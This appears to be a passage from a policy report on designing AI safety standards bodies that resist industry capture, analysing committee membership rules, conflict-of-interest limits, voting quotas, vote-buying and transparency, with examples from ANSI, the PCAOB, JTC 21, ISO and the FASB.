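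The data also don't show who was right. An expert who has worked with a drug's maker may know the drug better than anyone else on the committee. Researchers usually see only the ties that members declare, so they may misclassify some members as independent. A standards body could get better evidence by randomly assigning qualified experts to two panels, one with company ties and one without, and comparing the pass marks they choose for the same test.

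### Dividing the seats

The *Essential Requirements* of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits standards developers in the United States, include a rule on balance. The traditional criterion is that no single interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that deals with safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. ANSI also forbids any category, person or organisation from dominating the process. The American Association of Radon Scientists and Technologists (AARST) uses the one-third limit for its own committees.

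ANSI's balance rule is looser than it looks, because ANSI can approve a different formula and a standards developer whose committee is out of balance has to seek members from the missing groups, who may not join. Much of the rule's effect also depends on how the categories are drawn. They typically include producers, users and people with a general interest.

Suppose an AI committee has 12 members, with four seats each for developers, users and general-interest members. The users could be software companies that build products on the developers' models and want new models as soon as possible. If two of the general-interest members are consultants to AI companies, ten of the 12 members have a commercial reason to favour early release, even though no category holds more than a third of the seats. It would be safer to put developers, their large investors, their consultants and the customers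 that depend on them in a single category.

The US Congress chose a different method in 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and sets auditing standards. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it has five full-time members, and exactly two of them must be or have been certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must have stopped practising at least five years before joining the board. Members may not hold another job or share in an accounting firm's profits. They may draw a fixed pension from a former firm, which does not grow when the firm does well.

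The Act therefore guarantees the board some practical knowledge and prevents accountants from forming a majority. Because the limit covers anyone who has ever qualified, an accountant can't take one of the other three seats by leaving the profession. An AI body could similarly limit the number of members who have ever worked for a regulated company. This rule would be crude, since a researcher who spent six months at Google ten years ago would count toward the limit, but it would leave little room for argument about whom it covers.

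### Appointment, terms and withdrawal

Members also have reason to please whoever can reappoint or dismiss them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, appoints the PCAOB's members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the head of the central bank. Members serve staggered five-year terms, with a limit of two. The Act let the SEC dismiss them only for good cause until the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. In 2021 it removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited candidates for all five seats.

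Companies without seats on a board can still influence it by persuading the agency that appoints it. Splitting the appointments among several institutions and limiting members to a single term would both make this harder. Long terms are risky in AI, where expertise goes out of date quickly, so a body might choose four-year terms and replace a quarter of its members each year.

Cooling-off rules limit how soon people can move between a company and the body, in either direction. Without a rule for people who leave, a member might go easy on a company that could hire them the following year. Such rules are patchy even in established public bodies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reviewed 15 EU agencies and found that seven had rules on conflicts of interest from board members' later activities. Only four checked whether former staff obeyed restrictions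 on their new work, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

When a member's tie to a developer comes to light after an appointment, the usual remedy is recusal, or withdrawing from the decision. This can work when the decision concerns one model. Members with shares in its developer should withdraw, as should those with shares in a competitor, who might profit from a delay. But the general threshold affects every developer, so every member with a tie to any of them would have to withdraw. It would be simpler not to give those members a vote.

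### Europe's committee on AI standards

These rules can't work if nobody knows who the members are. Two private European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write AI standards. It is now turning the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as some used in workplaces and courts, into technical standards. Once the European Commission has assessed a standard and published its reference, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. JTC 21 does not set thresholds for the dangerous abilities of the most advanced models, but it faces similar decisions about how much risk is acceptable.

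CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they were involved. It counted 143 in its report *Bias baked in* (2025).

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
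| Companies | 54 | 38 per cent |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17 per cent |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16 per cent |
| Civil society | 13 | 9 per cent |
| Others | 29 | 20 per cent |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent, and companies alone made up 38 per cent, so how a body classifies consultants can decide whether industry appears to have a majority. Either figure would exceed ANSI's limit of one third for a single category on a safety committee.

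The count is incomplete, and people from companies may be more likely to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. More than 300 experts attended JTC 21's meeting in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. If exactly 300 attended, including all 143 people in the count, companies and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 26 to 78 per cent of them.

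The Commission's accounts are difficult to reconcile. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants still came from industry, and defended this as a functional feature of highly technical standards. In February 2026, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it said a 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, but it gave no response rate. If the "independents" included self-employed consultants, that alone might explain much of the difference.

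The Commission also acknowledged that it held no official figures. The committee's internal platform records which national standards organisation appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The gap is serious because a company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for a European consumer organisation, had also seen colleagues from one company support each other while representing different countries.

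A cap on seats per country can't prevent this, but a cap per corporate group could if it counted consultants with the clients who pay them. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The problem extends beyond one committee. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* partly because many standards organisations publish so little about who proposes and drafts their standards.

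### The chair and the first draft

A committee with balanced membership can still work from a company's text. Kris Shrishak, who took part in European standard-setting for a civil liberties group, said drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it, and they can comply more easily if the final standard stays close to it.

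For the British cyberattack test, the first draft might set the pass mark at "half of attempts completed" instead of the stricter "any completed attack". Members who prefer the stricter mark would have to persuade the committee to change the text, while those who like the draft could wait. Company employees had this advantage of drafting on the American committee that set limits for workplace chemicals, even though they could not vote.

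Large companies do not hold every leadership post in JTC 21. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management standards, and a trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not vote or draft.

When the work fell behind schedule, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. This may well be quicker, but a balanced committee of 300 offers little protection if the small group that finishes the text is not balanced. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

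The chair has similar power, usually deciding what the committee discusses and when to end the discussion. In Moynihan and colleagues' study, 12 of the 14 disease panels that disclosed industry ties had a chair with such ties. An AI standards body could reserve the chair for an unaffiliated member, have its own staff write the first draft, and publish companies' comments alongside it.

### Panels of independent experts

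For the most capable models, the EU AI Act relies on a scientific panel, established under Article 68. Its members must have expertise in AI and be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, must prevent and manage conflicts of interest. The Commission plans for up to 60 members, serving renewable two-year terms.

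The panel can warn the AI Office about dangerous models and help it develop evaluation methods. It only advises, so it doesn't show whether an equally independent group could set binding thresholds. Article 68 also leaves "independence" fairly open. It doesn't specify how long a former employee of a developer must wait, or what to do about a researcher who depends on cloud credits, so the people who select the members have to decide. Because the declarations are public, outsiders can at least dispute those decisions, which they can't do with JTC 21.

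Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent board that would decide how auditors should examine AI systems and the companies that build them, and would update its guidance as models change. They compare a developer that sets the standards for its own audit to a business that chooses its own accounting rules. The board would include people whom AI systems might harm as well as those who profit from them. The companies would also have an active role, partly because Manheim and colleagues think safety standards work better when an industry accepts them.

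They leave the board's structure and governance to a coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies, and concede that a board would not by itself prevent capture. If the developers help write the membership rules, they may not need many seats to influence the board. They could, for instance, agree to a majority of independent members and then argue for a definition of "independent" that includes their consultants.

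In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want a neutral organiser to lead the design of an American standards body. The organiser would bring in a defence research institution, a civil society group and measurement specialists to work with the companies and the government. The companies would still take part, but others would write the first draft. Nguyen and colleagues also want to reserve seats on the finished body for public-interest organisations and allied governments.

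### Are there enough unaffiliated experts?

The main objection to strict membership rules is that they exclude the people who know most. Nguyen and colleagues say the scarcest resource is people who can test advanced models in a scientifically valid way, and expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. The European Commission made a similar argument when it rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict, which the Commission said would shut out AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs.

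The Commission is right that a committee without any developers would know less, but company experts could answer questions, submit data and criticise drafts without having a vote. The voting members would need to understand the evidence well enough to spot weak arguments, but they wouldn't need to know how to build the tests. A board might need only 11 such people, and they could come from neighbouring fields. A virologist can judge whether a biological test resembles real laboratory work, and a statistician can tell whether ten attempts are enough.

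Government testing institutes are another source of members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to help write standards because they have in-house technical expertise and the credibility of a public institution. They have their own conflicts of interest, since a government that wants its country's AI companies to lead the world may also prefer lax thresholds. But their staff know how to run the tests and aren't paid by developers.

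Roberts and Ziosi instead think traditional standards organisations should handle well-established problems and leave fast-changing technical questions to newer, more agile institutions that work with them. A smaller technical group would need fewer unaffiliated experts, but the companies could more easily fill it with their own people, so it would need the same rules on members' ties to them.

Even without votes, company experts may be the only people with the relevant data, as they often were on the chemicals committee. Inviting experts from several developers helps a little, because they can point out flaws in each other's evidence, but they are less likely to question an assumption that makes the threshold more lenient for all of them. To check such assumptions, the board needs staff who can run their own tests.

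The shortage also affects how long a cooling-off period should be. Someone who left a developer last month knows its latest methods but may still hold shares and have close friends there. After five years, most of those ties will have weakened, and much of the technical knowledge will be out of date. One compromise is to let people who have recently left a developer and sold their shares work as technical advisers immediately, but make them wait three years before they can vote.

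### When public members drift towards industry

A body can start with a majority of unaffiliated members and lose it without changing its rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, must have more public governors than industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues describe worries about "composition drift" on its board, in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board then focuses less on the public's priorities. They give no figures on how common this is.

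A narrow majority is especially fragile. Suppose that an 11-member board has six unaffiliated members, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring a tie to a regulated company in any year. There is a 47 per cent chance that at least one will do so within a year, which is enough to end the majority. With eight unaffiliated members, three would have to acquire ties, and the chance of that is only about 4 per cent. (Both figures assume that members acquire ties independently of one another and that nobody is replaced during the year.)

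Members should therefore have to report new ties immediately, and anyone in an unaffiliated seat who acquires a tie should lose the seat. Someone other than the board should check the declarations, because members may be reluctant to expel a colleague they like. The declarations should also be public, unlike those of the chemicals committee.

Drift is harder to detect when members have no formal tie to a developer yet. An evaluator in her thirties may expect to work for a developer one day, since most of the well-paid jobs are there, and she may not want a reputation for being difficult. Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a profession with stable careers and its own conflict-of-interest rules, so that fewer people treat it as a stop on the way to an AI company. Until such careers exist, a body could give some seats to people near retirement, who have less to gain from pleasing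 a future employer.

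## How the body votes

A majority of unaffiliated members protects the public only if the voting rule lets that majority act. The rule's most important number is the quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. If the quota is too low, the companies' representatives can loosen a threshold by themselves, and if it is too high, they can block everyone else from tightening one.

### Choosing a quota

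Suppose that a board has n seats, that companies hold k of them, and that the quota is q. Everyone attends, and the company members vote together. They cannot loosen a threshold alone if they have fewer votes than the quota:

k < q

The other members have n − k votes. The companies cannot block a tightening if those votes are enough to reach the quota:

n − k ≥ q

On a board of 12 with four company seats, the quotas that meet both conditions are therefore 5, 6, 7 and 8. At a quota of 9, the eight other members are one vote short, so the companies have a veto.

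Quotas of 5 and 6 have a different flaw, because six members could pass a threshold and the other six could then repeal it. If the board uses one quota for every decision, the sensible choices are 7 and 8.

No quota meets both conditions if the companies hold half of the seats or more. A higher quota allows fewer company members. With 12 seats, a quota of 8 allows four and a quota of 9 allows three. The traditional American limit of one third for any interest category on a safety committee is therefore the most that a two-thirds quota allows.

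A quota of 8 is a problem in practice because a tightening that the companies oppose needs the support of all eight unaffiliated members. The companies cannot block it alone, but they have to persuade only one of the eight. If one unaffiliated member falls ill, only seven votes remain, and the companies have a veto until she returns.

### Winning over the other members

The table shows what happens if each of the eight unaffiliated members independently has a 20 per cent chance of adopting the companies' view. At a quota of 7, for example, the companies need at least three of them to pass a lax rule. The chance of winning over none is 16.8 per cent, exactly one 33.6 per cent, and exactly two 29.4 per cent, which leaves about 20 per cent for three or more.

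| Quota | Unaffiliated votes the companies need for a lax rule | Chance that a lax rule passes | Chance that a tightening passes against the companies' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 94% |
| 6 | 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 7 | 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 5.6% | 17% |
| 9 | 5 | 1.0% | 0% |

Requiring a supermajority by raising the quota from 7 to 9 cuts the chance of a lax rule by a factor of about 20. But it also makes proposals that would protect the public less likely to pass, as the last column shows, because they need to meet the same quota.

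The protection against lax rules also depends on the members forming their views separately. If all eight rely on the same misleading company study, they may change their minds together. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, a lax rule passes 20 per cent of the time at every quota, including unanimity.

Real boards will fall in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared source misleads all eight members. Otherwise, each member has an 11 per cent chance of being won over separately, which keeps the overall chance for any one member at 20 per cent. A lax rule then passes 14.5 per cent of the time at a quota of 7, 10.7 per cent at 8 and 10.1 per cent at 9. Raising the quota removes most of the risk from separate mistakes, but the 10 per cent risk from the shared source remains.

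Members should therefore be independent of one another as well as of the companies. Eight professors with no company ties may still have trained in the same laboratory, use the same test software and read the same unpublished data. A board could reduce this risk by having different institutions appoint its members and by giving some members separate testing teams. It could also ask each member to write down a preferred pass mark, with reasons, before discussion starts, so that the most confident speaker doesn't determine everyone's opinion.

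A similar point applies to the board's size. In *Response to FAF Exposure Draft*, Colson, Benston and colleagues (2008) used Condorcet's theorem to argue against shrinking the board that writes American accounting standards. According to the theorem, a larger group of neutral judges is more likely to reach the right answer, but only if each judge is right more often than not and they don't all make the same mistakes. Adding four more people who rely on the same company data would therefore achieve little.

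### Buying votes cheaply

Companies could also offer members something in return for their votes. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* how an outsider could buy a committee's decision for almost nothing by promising large payments only to members whose votes turn out to be decisive.

In an invented example, a company wants the board of 12 to loosen a threshold, which requires the quota of 9 votes. It has the four company votes and needs five more. Each of the eight unaffiliated members would dislike the lax threshold as much as losing £100,000. The company promises each of them £110,000 for voting in favour if that vote decides the result, and £1,000 if it doesn't.

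If a member's vote won't change the result, she gains £1,000 by supporting the proposal. If her vote is decisive, she gains £110,000 and loses £100,000. She does better by voting in favour either way, and so does everyone else. The proposal gets all 12 votes, three more than it needs, so nobody's vote is decisive. The company pays the eight members a total of £8,000 for a decision they dislike as much as losing £800,000 between them.

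The scheme requires members to trust the company's promise, and the company to see how each member voted. It also assumes that nobody makes a rival offer, that the members can't agree among themselves to refuse, and that they care about the result but not about how they themselves vote. If a member would give up £20,000 to avoid having voted for a lax threshold, £1,000 won't persuade her. The company would have to offer every member more than £20,000, and its bill would rise to over £160,000.

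A company can hint at future consulting work or access to its models, even though it could hardly write such a contract and few experts would accept a cash bribe. Each member may then reason that their own vote won't matter. Raising the quota helps little unless it requires unanimity. At a quota of 11, a vote of 12 to 0 still leaves one vote to spare, so the bill stays at £8,000. Unanimity makes every vote decisive and raises the cost to £880,000. Secret ballots would also disrupt the scheme, though they would make members less accountable for their votes.

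### Why not require unanimity?

If the board required unanimity for every decision, each company member could veto any tightening. Requiring unanimity only for loosening would avoid this. But *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that unanimity can lead to worse decisions even if every member is honest and wants the same result.

The reasoning in a model of jury voting also applies to a board deciding whether to loosen a threshold. In the model, each member privately sees one piece of evidence, which is more likely to be right than wrong. All the pieces are equally reliable, and errors in one are independent of errors in the others. The members vote once, without talking first, and each considers the cases where her vote would change the result.

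Suppose one member's evidence suggests the change is dangerous. Under unanimity, her vote matters only if the other 11 all vote to loosen. If they do, most of them have presumably seen reassuring evidence, which outweighs her worrying result. She may therefore vote to loosen despite what she saw. When everyone reasons like this, the body can vote unanimously to loosen even though many members have seen worrying evidence.

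The table applies their model to a board of 12. Each piece of evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, the change is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and the members consider both kinds of mistake equally bad.

| Rule for loosening | Loosens when the change is dangerous | Refuses when the change is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 votes | 3.9% | 12% |
| Unanimity, if members simply follow their own evidence | About 1 in 1.9 million | 98.6% |
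| Unanimity, if members reason strategically | 21% | 48% |

With strategic members, unanimity leads to more of both kinds of mistake than a simple majority does. A larger board would not solve this, because the 21 per cent would rise towards 23. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that with a fixed quota below 100 per cent, both kinds of mistake become rarer as the group grows.

The model's weakest assumption for a standards body is that members don't talk to one another. Members who trust one another and want the same thing can share all their evidence, and the quota then makes much less difference. A board with company members can't rely on such openness, because someone who profits from a lax threshold has a reason to withhold worrying results. The model is therefore a better argument for making members share their test results than for any particular quota. It also gives the board a reason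 not to require unanimity, since a quota of 8 or 9 already prevents most lax rules when members judge separately.

### How a high quota protects an old threshold

The main weakness of a supermajority requirement is that it protects whatever rule is already in force, whether that is a strict threshold, a lax one that made sense two years ago, or no threshold at all. A new body starts with no threshold, so its first proposal needs a supermajority, just as any later change does.

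The British cyberattack test, in which a model makes ten attempts to take over a simulated network, illustrates the effect. Suppose the board has to choose how many completed attacks put a model above the threshold. A lower number is stricter. The eight unaffiliated members prefer 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The four company members prefer 7, because neither version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would reach it (the earlier one completed three attacks and the later one six). The board changes the number one step at a time, and members vote for any step towards the number they prefer.

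| Quota | Final number if the board starts at 7 | Final number if the board starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 |

At a quota of 9, the same 12 people with the same opinions end up with a threshold of 7 or 2, depending on where they started. If they start at 7, the companies can block even the first step down to 6. If they start at 1, the higher quota keeps the threshold strict.

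The companies affect the outcome even when they lose every vote. Colson and colleagues explain that if everyone's preferences lie along a line, a simple majority vote tends to produce the result the middle member wants. The four company votes change who that member is. From a starting point of 7, the eight unaffiliated members would have reached 3 by themselves, with a simple majority of five votes. On the full board, where a decision needs seven votes, they stop at 4.

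### Making thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen

The simplest remedy is to set two quotas, such as seven votes to tighten a threshold and nine to loosen it. In the earlier example, where each unaffiliated member has a 20 per cent chance of siding with the companies, a lax rule would then pass 1.0 per cent of the time and a tightening 50 per cent. If tightening took only six votes, it would pass 80 per cent of the time. Six members could no longer reverse a tightening passed by the other six, because loosening would still take nine votes.

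The board would need a way to tell which quota applies, because a company might present a cut from ten attempts per test to three as a way to save money, even though it would make dangerous models more likely to pass. The board could apply the old and new rules to the same set of existing models. If any model moved from above the threshold to below it, the change would count as a loosening. Replacing "any completed attack" with "half of attempts completed" would be a loosening, because the April version of Mythos Preview would move below the threshold.

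Two quotas make it harder to correct a threshold that is too strict. If a test turned out to exaggerate the danger, four members could keep its threshold in force against the wishes of the other eight. Members who foresee this may hesitate to tighten a threshold. Letting seven members tighten a threshold for six months at a time would help, with the old one returning unless they voted again.

If thresholds have expiry dates, an old one can't stay in force just because nobody can agree on a new one. ANSI (2025) withdraws an American standard after five years if its developer has not revised it, reaffirmed it or obtained an extension. Approval normally ends automatically after ten years. Five years is far too long for an AI threshold.

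If nothing replaces an expired threshold, the companies can let a strict one lapse by refusing to renew it. Suppose instead that the fallback is the strictest of the three illustrative marks for the cyberattack test, "half of the steps", which even Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed. The companies would then prefer "any completed attack" and have a reason to vote for it.

But a harsh fallback also gives unaffiliated members who like it a reason to block renewal. And if nobody believes the government would stop every release, the companies may let the threshold expire and wait for an exemption. A fallback that the government is willing to enforce is more useful than a stricter one that it isn't willing to enforce.

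The rules could also lower the mark automatically, from five completed attacks to four after a year and three after two years, unless nine members voted to stop it. The companies would then need five unaffiliated votes to keep the old mark, instead of one or two to block a new one. But a schedule wouldn't depend on whether defences had improved, so it could become too strict or too slow. The board could instead tie the change to evidence. For example, if criminals carried out a serious attack using a model that had passed the test, the mark could fall to that model's score until the board next voted. The companies would probably then dispute whether the model had made a difference to the attack.

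The board can also count the unaffiliated members' votes separately, much as the North American electricity grid's standards body counts ballots by category. A proposal to loosen a threshold would need seven votes overall, including five from the eight unaffiliated members. The chance of a lax rule is 1.0 per cent, the same as with a quota of nine, but the companies cannot veto a tightening that needs seven votes.

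A separate majority of unaffiliated members also gives more protection if the companies gain seats. Suppose the board adds two company members and keeps its quota for loosening at 9. The six company members would then need only three unaffiliated votes instead of five, whereas a separate majority would still require five. This protection depends entirely on who counts as unaffiliated. The companies may also ask for a matching majority among their own members, and if the board agreed to that for tightenings, they would regain their veto.

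None of these rules help if a proposal never reaches a vote. According to Colson and colleagues, setting the agenda is the most powerful way for a chair or a core group to control a committee's decisions. The board could let any three unaffiliated members force a vote within 30 days on a proposal to tighten a threshold.

### The quotas at ANSI and ISO

ANSI lets each standards developer it accredits propose its own voting threshold. In ANSI's example, a majority of the committee must take part, counting abstentions, and two thirds of those voting for or against must approve.

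Counting votes cast instead of seats makes a large difference when turnout is low. On the board of 12, seven members are enough for a valid ballot. If the four company members vote to loosen a threshold, two others vote against and one abstains, the proposal passes with two thirds of the six votes cast and no outside support. If the rule counted all 12 seats, the proposal would need eight votes.

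ANSI has some safeguards against this. Every member must have an opportunity to vote, including those who miss a meeting. The standards developer must try to resolve objections and report any that remain to the whole committee, whose members can then change their votes. A standards body for AI could address the problem more directly by counting the quota for loosening a threshold against all seats, so that staying away has the same effect as voting no.

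ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, use a stricter two-part test. Their members are national standards organisations, and those that commit to active work on a committee are its "P-members". Under the two bodies' rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a draft passes if at least two thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. The test applies to both the 12-week vote on a draft and the six-week vote on the final text, but a draft that passes without technical changes can skip the final vote. The new edition of these rules was due to apply from 5 October 2026, according to *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026).

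If only P-members vote, a draft needs three quarters of the votes rather than two thirds, because no more than a quarter can be against. Suppose 24 P-members vote, 17 for and 7 against. The draft has 71 per cent support, but it fails because 29 per cent of the votes are against. If eight other national organisations also vote in favour, the votes against fall to 22 per cent and the draft passes.

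In a technical committee, a vote against also counts only if it comes with technical comments. That may cause trouble for AI thresholds, because a country could accept the test and still consider the remaining risk too high. If the committee's leaders don't regard such an objection as technical and can't settle the matter with the country, the objection goes to ISO's or the IEC's technical management board.

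Before these votes, the committee's chair must judge whether there is consensus, meaning that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point. Opponents have a right to a hearing and an appeal, but not a veto. If the chair is unsure, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may be enough to move the draft forward. When a final draft fails, the committee can revise it, publish it as a less authoritative technical specification, or cancel the project. No strict standard takes effect by default, so companies that prefer no standard can gain from a failed vote.

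Whose votes count can matter as much as the percentage needed for approval. When two ISO committees developed a standard together, the approval test used to count only the votes of the P-members of the committee that ran the project. ISO has changed the test to count the P-members of every committee taking part, with one vote per country.

### The accounting board that kept changing its quota

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules American companies follow for reporting their profits. It is a private body, but the SEC, the financial markets regulator, recognises its standards as authoritative. FASB's parent organisation, the Financial Accounting Foundation, has repeatedly changed the number of votes needed to pass a standard. The dates below come from the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*.

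| From | Members | Votes needed | Members who can block a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 1977 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1991 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2002 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2008 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2010 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The committee that designed the board wanted five votes because it thought standards needed general acceptance. According to Colson and colleagues, it was particularly worried about the four members assigned by the accountants' professional body, who could have passed standards over everyone else's objections. Five votes prevented that, but also let the accountants block any standard. With four seats out of seven, no quota could have prevented both. The better solution was to change the membership, and Colson and colleagues report that the board no longer had an obvious bloc of four when the foundation lowered the quota. (They date that change to 1989 and leave out the later reversals,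 so the SEC Historical Society's date of 1977 seems more reliable.)

By the late 1980s, large companies wanted the board to slow down. Larson (1988), a trustee and president of the foundation, recorded a meeting with John Reed, the head of Citicorp, who led work on accounting for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Reed said that some members thought the board issued too many standards, was too theoretical and didn't listen to industry. At an earlier Roundtable meeting, more than two thirds of the executives had supported a study of whether to move standard-setting to the SEC. One told Reed privately that he would prefer the SEC, partly because it was too busy to take up unnecessary issues.

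Larson told the FASB's chairman that it would be a serious mistake to underestimate the strength of these feelings. He also thought Congress and the SEC might object if industry gained too much influence. The foundation restored the five-vote quota in 1991 to slow the release of controversial standards. The timing suggests that corporate pressure played a part, but Larson's memo doesn't list the voting rule among the complaints, so it doesn't show that the Roundtable asked for this change. The change did not satisfy Reed, who complained to the SEC again in 1993. The FASB replied that his concerns were not new.

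In 2002 the trustees wanted faster decisions, so the Financial Accounting Foundation (2002) announced that four votes would again be enough, effective immediately. It said this would make the board more efficient without reducing the quality of its work. It also considered cutting the board from seven members to five, but kept seven.

The foundation made that cut in 2008 and kept the simple majority, which now meant three votes. CFO's *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time* (2008) reports that the trustees feared requiring four votes would let a single member stall a rule. But one member could have done so only if a colleague was absent or also opposed the rule, since otherwise the other four votes would have passed it.

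Colson and colleagues wanted a supermajority instead. They argued that the board's rules were expensive to follow and that the government punished companies for breaking them, so a majority should have to convince more of the board before adopting one. If it couldn't, they doubted that the public would accept the result. This argument is stronger when the board is adding a burden on companies than when it is removing a protection, and it leaves out the people who suffer while the board fails to agree.

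It is hard to tell how much the quota affected the board's speed. Colson and colleagues cite 2007 research by Karim Jamal and Shyam Sunder, who found the FASB slower than the other private standard-setters they compared it with, even though it had used a simple majority for five years. Jamal and Sunder blamed its centralised way of working. They also found other standards organisations that required 70 per cent, 75 per cent or unanimity. A standards body can therefore work with a higher threshold than a simple majority, and a simple majority does not guarantee speed.

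A vote in 2009 shows how a low quota can help a powerful industry. During the financial crisis, members of Congress gave the FASB's chairman three weeks to change rules that made banks report large losses on troubled investments. The board received more than 600 comments within two weeks and then approved the changes. One of them let banks keep part of those losses out of their reported profits. According to Accounting Today, two of the five members, Thomas Linsmeier and Marc Siegel, opposed that change, which passed three to two.

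A quota of four would have stopped that change, at least until another member gave way or Congress changed the rule. The same quota would have made it harder to adopt a strict rule. If tightening a rule had required three votes and loosening it four, the board could have adopted strict rules by a simple majority, and two members could still have resisted pressure to weaken them.

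## What the body must publish

Two members of the American accounting board voted against its 2009 concession to the banks, and their names are public. But a list of votes doesn't show who suggested a change or whether the evidence supported it. A standards body for AI would also have to publish how it chose each threshold and how real models performed against it, so that outsiders could recognise a lax one.

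### Contents of the public record

| What the body publishes | Laxity it can expose |
|---|---|
| Members' declared interests, updated when they change | Members who profit from a lax threshold vote on it |
| Every draft, with the name of its author | A company's own text becomes the standard |
| All comments, each with an answer | The body accepts companies' objections and ignores stronger ones from other people |
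| The evidence and reasons for each pass mark, including the marks it rejected | The mark sits just above the best current model's score, or depends on data nobody can check |
| Each member's vote | A supposedly unaffiliated member regularly sides with one company |
| Dissenting members' reasons | The majority overlooked a danger or played it down |
| Every later loosening, with its reason | Several small changes add up to a large one |
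| Each model's result and the test conditions | The body tests half-heartedly, exempts a model or ignores its own threshold |

The reasons need the most detail. Suppose the body chooses "half of attempts completed" as the pass mark for the British cyberattack test. If it says only that experts recommended this mark, nobody can argue with the choice. A useful explanation would describe the attack the body fears, give the evidence that the simulation is easier than a real network, and list which existing models would pass at each mark the body considered. Readers could then see which models pass at the chosen mark and check whether their developers had asked for the more lenient mark.

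The body should also publish the evidence itself where it can, which the workplace chemicals committee often failed to do.

A log of every rule the body loosens helps because each change may look harmless on its own. If the body cuts the cyberattack test from ten attempts to six and later to three, the two cuts together double the chance that a model which succeeds one time in ten never succeeds in the test. The log should compare each new rule with the original as well as the previous one.

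The results should include abandoned tests and withdrawn models. Otherwise, a developer could keep resubmitting a barely changed model until it passed by chance. A model that completes 60 per cent of attacks has a 17 per cent chance of falling below the "half of attempts" mark if it takes the ten-attempt test once, and a 42 per cent chance of doing so at least once if it takes the test three times.

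### How publicity affects members

Members who care about their reputation may vote differently when the public can see their votes. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) models a committee whose members each want to look capable. If the public sees only the final decision, it judges every member by that decision, and members lean towards whatever the voting rule already favours. When a reform needs a supermajority, they therefore vote against it more often. When individual votes are public, this effect disappears and the committee accepts more reforms.

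On a board that needed nine votes out of 12 for any change, secrecy would therefore make members slower to loosen or tighten a threshold. If only loosening needed nine votes, secrecy would mainly discourage loosening. Levy also found that secrecy can produce better decisions than openness under the right voting rule. But the model is about members who want to look competent, and a member who hopes to work for a developer may care more about looking friendly to that company.

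Publicity can also make experts play safe. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing the consequences of an expert's decision and seeing the decision itself. If an employer or the public sees the decision, the expert may ignore her own evidence and do what people expect a capable expert to do. The decision is then more likely to be wrong, and observers find it harder to tell how capable she is.

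In a hypothetical example, 60 per cent of new models are harmless and 40 per cent are dangerous. Half of all experts are able and judge a model correctly 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are right 50 per cent of the time. No expert knows which group she belongs to. One expert's evidence suggests that a new model is dangerous, so there is a 61 per cent chance that it is. The table shows the probability that observers would then assign to her being able, if they assume that experts vote honestly.

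| What observers learn | If she votes "dangerous" | If she votes "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Only her vote | 46% | 54% |
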